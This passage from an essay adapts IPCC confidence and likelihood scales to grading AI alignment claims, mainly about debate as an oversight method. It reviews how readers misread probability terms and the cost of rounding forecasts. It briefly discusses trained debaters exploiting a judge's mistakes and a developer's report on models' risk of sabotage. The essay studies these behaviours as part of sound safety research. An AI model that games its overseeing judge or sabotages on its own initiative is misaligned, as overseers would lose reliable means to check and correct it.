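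Confidence levels made up 94% of the terms in one of the 2019 summaries and 98.5% in the other. So in these reports, the confidence scale, which lost its numbers in 2010, has almost replaced the likelihood scale, which is still numerical. One reason is that few of the authors came from Working Group I, whose physical scientists use likelihood terms the most.

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people who had written the 2019 reports or trained their authors. Most thought likelihood describes what a model or statistical analysis shows, and confidence is a separate judgement about whether to believe it. But one said that "very confident" and "very likely" express similar levels of trust, which is the confusion the 2010 rules were meant to end. Some teams wrote their text first and added the grades at the end, and one author's team leader encouraged everyone to finish each section with a graded sentence.

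Low-confidence findings are common in the chapters but rare in the summaries. One author explained that governments could reasonably ask why scientists were reporting things they didn't know. Leaving these findings out makes sense when space is short, but someone who reads only the summary will think the field is more certain than it is.

*Uncertainty* suggests that authors also add grades because they expect governments to demand them. Saudi Arabia opened the 2021 approval meeting by pointing out passages without graded language, and according to the chapter its delegates used such complaints to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings that are hard to quantify. Germany, by contrast, questioned a grade, asking why the summary called it "virtually certain" rather than a fact that land will keep warming more than the ocean. The authors replied that natural variability could temporarily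 hide the difference.

Authors who expect delegates to dispute a finding sometimes leave it in the main report, where fewer delegates will examine it. According to the chapter, research that is hard to grade gets left out of the key findings. This criticism applies especially to Indigenous knowledge and to social science that interprets how people see their situation. Something similar could happen to alignment research if a developer dismissed every objection to debate as an alignment method that came without a probability.

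### How authors read the terms

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of scientists who were working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. Of the 346 people who followed the survey link, between 210 and 247 answered each question about confidence levels. Among the 16 physical scientists who answered, 81% said they followed the IPCC's guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists, life scientists and engineers.

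The scientists chose confidence levels for different combinations of evidence and agreement. Stronger evidence raised their confidence somewhat more than stronger agreement did. The guidance advises giving no level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12% of the scientists chose that option for that combination.

Kause and colleagues then asked what range of probabilities the scientists would attach to phrases such as "likely, with medium confidence". They counted an answer as correct if it fell entirely within the IPCC's own range:

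| Phrase | IPCC range | Answers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Each scientist judged each of the four phrases twice, once by itself and once in a sentence from an IPCC report. Of those who worked in a single discipline, 29% gave no correct answer in eight attempts.

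Some of these mistakes are understandable. A scientist who reads "likely, medium confidence" as 55–85% has probably moved the figure towards 50% because the evidence is weaker. Some IPCC teams make this adjustment in their own findings and others don't, so a government official is unlikely to be able to tell which reading is intended.

### What ordinary readers understand

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues ran the largest test of the likelihood terms. They showed eight sentences from the IPCC reports to almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and asked them to estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). The terms tested were "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

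In every sample, people gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. According to Fordham University, most people who read that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent took it to mean about 70%, even though they had the IPCC's table of definitions. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* had already described a similar experiment in 2009.

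This is a serious problem for anyone reporting credences about debate in words. Suppose one researcher gives 95% to a precise version of "debate breaks" and another gives 70%. If the first writes "very likely", many readers will think she means 70% and will see no disagreement.

As a remedy, Budescu's team showed a second, randomly chosen group the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This group's estimates matched the IPCC's definitions more often, and twice as often for the most extreme terms. Its members also agreed with each other more, both within each country and across languages. A participant who has just read "greater than 90%" may only be repeating it, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would act differently. But the wording is meant to convey the authors' number, and printing the number does that better.

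The other remedy is to change the definitions to match how people use the terms. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) asked Americans what the four terms meant in daily life and chose the boundaries that best fitted the answers. They then checked the new definitions against how Australian and British participants had interpreted the IPCC's sentences. About 40% of those interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

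That is an improvement, but most readings still didn't match. The new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are also wider, and so less informative. Budescu recommends doing both, and letting authors narrow a range when they can, as in "likely (65–75%)". For debate, it would be simpler to give the number and treat the word as optional.

Misreading every estimate as closer to 50% matters more if the authors were already too cautious. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) presents a paper that concluded the IPCC's language about uncertainty was overly conservative.

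### Letting the stakes choose the range

Readers who understand both scales still have to decide how to use them. Standard decision theory needs one probability for each outcome, but an IPCC finding often gives a range of probabilities and a confidence level. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), the philosophers Bradley, Helgeson and Hill looked for a way to use both.

The IPCC ranks its confidence levels but doesn't say how much more confidence "high" represents than "medium". The levels therefore don't give us the numerical weights we would need to average possible probabilities by our confidence in each.

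Bradley and colleagues use a model by Brian Hill that needs only the ranking. It starts with a set of ranges, each inside the next. For example, your best estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow might be 40–60%. You would be more confident that the right figure lies between 30% and 70%, and more confident still about 10–90%. A decision then takes three steps:

1. Work out how much is at stake.
2. Choose the confidence level that a decision of that importance requires, and take the range that goes with it.
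3. Apply a rule for acting on a range. A cautious rule is to compare the worst expected result of each option and pick the option whose worst is best.

Their main illustration is climate sensitivity. The Fifth Assessment said with medium confidence that the chance of a value above 6 °C was at most 10%. Bradley and colleagues show how the same body of evidence might support a limit of 20% with high confidence. (The 20% is hypothetical. The published findings support only a looser limit. They gave at least a 66% chance, with high confidence, to values between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, which leaves at most 34% for everything else.)

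Suppose a village can spend £15,000 on a precaution that would prevent £100,000 of damage if sensitivity is above 6 °C, and a national electricity grid can spend £15 billion to prevent £100 billion of damage in the same case. Someone who puts the chance at 8% and cares only about expected costs would reject both, because multiplying every sum by a million doesn't change the comparison.

In Hill's model, the village and the grid's managers can reach different answers. The village might settle for medium confidence. Its worst case is then a 10% chance, so the precaution saves at most £10,000 on average and isn't worth buying. The grid's managers would want high confidence, which makes their worst case a 20% chance. The precaution could then save £20 billion on average, so they should buy it.

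This is a sensible way to be more careful when more is at stake, and it divides the work well, with scientists supplying the ranges and the people affected deciding how much confidence they need. But the model doesn't include a method for making that decision, and using it still requires a shared understanding of what "high confidence" means. Also, as Elga pointed out, someone who applies a worst-case rule to each choice separately can miss a guaranteed gain.

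Bradley and colleagues had found no case in which the IPCC gave probabilities for the same outcome at two confidence levels. They recommend that authors sometimes do so, for instance by reporting "less than 10% with medium confidence, and less than 20% with high confidence". Authors who give only one level partly decide for readers how cautious to be. Giving two would also suit claims about debate, because funders and developers need different amounts of caution.

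### What rounding costs

Numbers and ranges are worth the trouble only if people can make such fine distinctions, which many foreign policy analysts have doubted. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and he took it as encouragement.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then measure how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category, and calculated how much its Brier score worsened. With three equal categories, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83%.

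The table shows the median increase in error across questions:

| Forecasters | Seven official US terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The losses for superforecasters look enormous partly because their original errors were so small. If someone gives 98% to an event that happens, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 83% raises that to 0.028, about 70 times as much, though it is still a good score. Rounding to the official US terms reduced accuracy less than rounding to seven equal categories because the official terms have narrower categories at the ends, where superforecasters make many of their best forecasts.

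When ordinary forecasters gave very high or very low probabilities, rounding them into seven equal categories slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median logarithmic score by 7.5%. Many of those forecasts were presumably overconfident, so moving 99% to 93% made them better. Rounding might well also help a researcher who gives 99% to a theoretical claim about alignment but has no record of being right at that level.

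The study doesn't show how finely anyone can judge alignment claims, because its questions were clear and people made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. Someone who can distinguish 60% from 65% for an election next month may be unable to do so for debate between systems that don't exist. Sorting ordinary forecasters' estimates into seven categories lost almost no information, so there is little reason to report "63%" for a claim about debate. Using only two or three categories, such as "probably breaks" and "probably holds", lost useful information even from untrained people.

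Readers treat confidence levels as a crude probability scale when a report gives no other indication of probability. Friedman and colleagues cite the example of a 2017 US intelligence assessment that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this claim, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The assessment included a scale of probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements, so readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely or only less well supported.

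AI developers have used equally loose wording. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic described a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. One reader could take this phrase to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. The IPCC's terms wouldn't help much, since both figures count as "exceptionally unlikely". A developer who has to justify deploying a system needs to say which figure is closer.

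### Grading the claim about debate

A version of the IPCC's scales for alignment claims should start with the clarity test and give no grade to a claim that fails it. "Debate breaks for advanced models" would fail. The four more precise versions from earlier come close enough to passing to be graded.

The next step is to grade evidence and agreement separately. One scientist told Kause and colleagues that the two can't be "squashed into a single confidence statement", and this seems right for claims about debate. A theorem may have strong evidence behind it before most researchers have read it, and researchers may agree on an argument that nobody has tested.

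In place of a confidence level, the assessors could give a credence with two ranges, as Bradley and colleagues suggest. The ranges need a definition, or "high confidence" will again mean something different to each team. One possibility is to tie them to how much the credence might move. The assessors would choose the narrower range so that, a year later, a fresh panel's credence has a two in three chance of falling inside it, and the wider range so that the chance is nine in ten. Other people could then check the ranges without waiting for anyone to settle the claim. A fresh panel is necessary because the original assessors could otherwise protect their record by refusing to change their minds. (This would test only whether they know how unstable opinion is. Two panels can share the same mistake.)

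The grades and ranges below are illustrative, and the credences are those of the imaginary researcher. No panel has assessed these statements.

| Version of "debate breaks" | Evidence | Agreement | Credence | Narrower range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules make honesty the winning strategy for debaters with limited computing power, even on stable problems. | Medium, against | High, against | 2% | 1–4% | 0–10% |
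| In the first published attempt to train a leading model through debate on open-ended research tasks, the judge's verdicts match the truth less well at the end than at the start. | Limited, mixed | Low | 55% | 40–70% | 10–90% |
| After a debate between the strongest models of 2028, non-experts choose the correct one of two answers less than 75% of the time. | Medium, for | Medium | 80% | 70–90% | 45–95% |
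| A model can be honest in every debate and still do serious harm if its developer uses no other safeguard. | Robust, for | High, for | 98% | 97–99% | 90–100% |

Published proofs contradict the claim about rules, but an earlier version of one proof was faulty and the newer work builds on similar ideas, so the evidence gets "medium". A computer-checked proof would justify "robust" if outside experts confirmed that its formal statement matched the intended one.

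The evidence on training is limited because the most encouraging experiment used mathematics problems, which have definite answers, rather than open-ended research. Under the IPCC's rules, the assessment would stop at "limited evidence, low agreement". That seems too strict for a claim this specific, because a funder still has to decide whether to pay for a larger experiment. She can see from the wide range that one good result could change the credence completely.

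The main evidence on human judges is the experiment that ended at 57.6%, and the study of rhetorical tricks adds some support. Better debaters or better instructions could raise accuracy by 2028, so the wider range extends below 50%. The result on hidden information and the debate safety case both support the last claim.

Hill's model shows how people could use the two ranges. Suppose a funder would pay for the training experiment if there were at least a 25% chance that the judge's verdicts don't get worse. A grant is a fairly small commitment, so she can use the narrower range. Its worst end puts the chance of failure at 70% and the chance of success at 30%, so she funds the experiment. A developer who planned to rely on this training would have far more at stake and should use the wider range. Its worst end puts the chance of success at 10%, which is below even the funder's 25% threshold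 and far below what would be needed for safety.

### Where the comparison with climate science fails

The IPCC's grades summarise a huge literature, while about a dozen papers supply most of the evidence in the table above. With so few, one new paper can move a claim from "limited" to "medium", or show that an earlier grade was wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence in a small field, where the same people may write the papers, review them and sit on the panel.

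Climate scientists can often check one kind of evidence against another, as they did for climate sensitivity. Research on debate has both proofs and experiments, but they mostly answer different questions, so a proof that honesty can win doesn't help confirm a measurement of how well people judge debates. The experiments also share weaknesses, since they tend to use models from the same few companies and questions whose answers the researchers already know.

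A proof doesn't fit the evidence scale well either. The IPCC rates evidence by how many studies there are, how good they are, and whether they agree. A proof counts as only one study, but if it is correct, it settles the mathematical claim. Counting studies can also overstate the evidence, since a hundred experiments on today's models could still be limited evidence about much stronger ones. Assessors of alignment claims should therefore rate indirectness separately, as GRADE does.

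AI systems also change much faster than the climate. Doubling carbon dioxide meant the same thing in 2021 as in 2013, so the Sixth Assessment could add new evidence to old. But "the strongest models" refers to different systems every few months, and the debate experiments from 2025 used models that are now well behind the best. An assessment published every seven years would be out of date for most of that time. Each grade needs a date and a list of the models its evidence came from, and the assessors should review it whenever much stronger models appear. Theorems last longer, but they can also stop applying, for example if developers start to pair a strong debater with a much weaker opponent.

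Finally, a debater in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the critics without a word limit did, whereas the climate doesn't respond to how scientists measure it. A judge's accuracy before the debaters are trained may therefore be weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards, so assessors should give more weight to tests with debaters trained hard against that particular judge.
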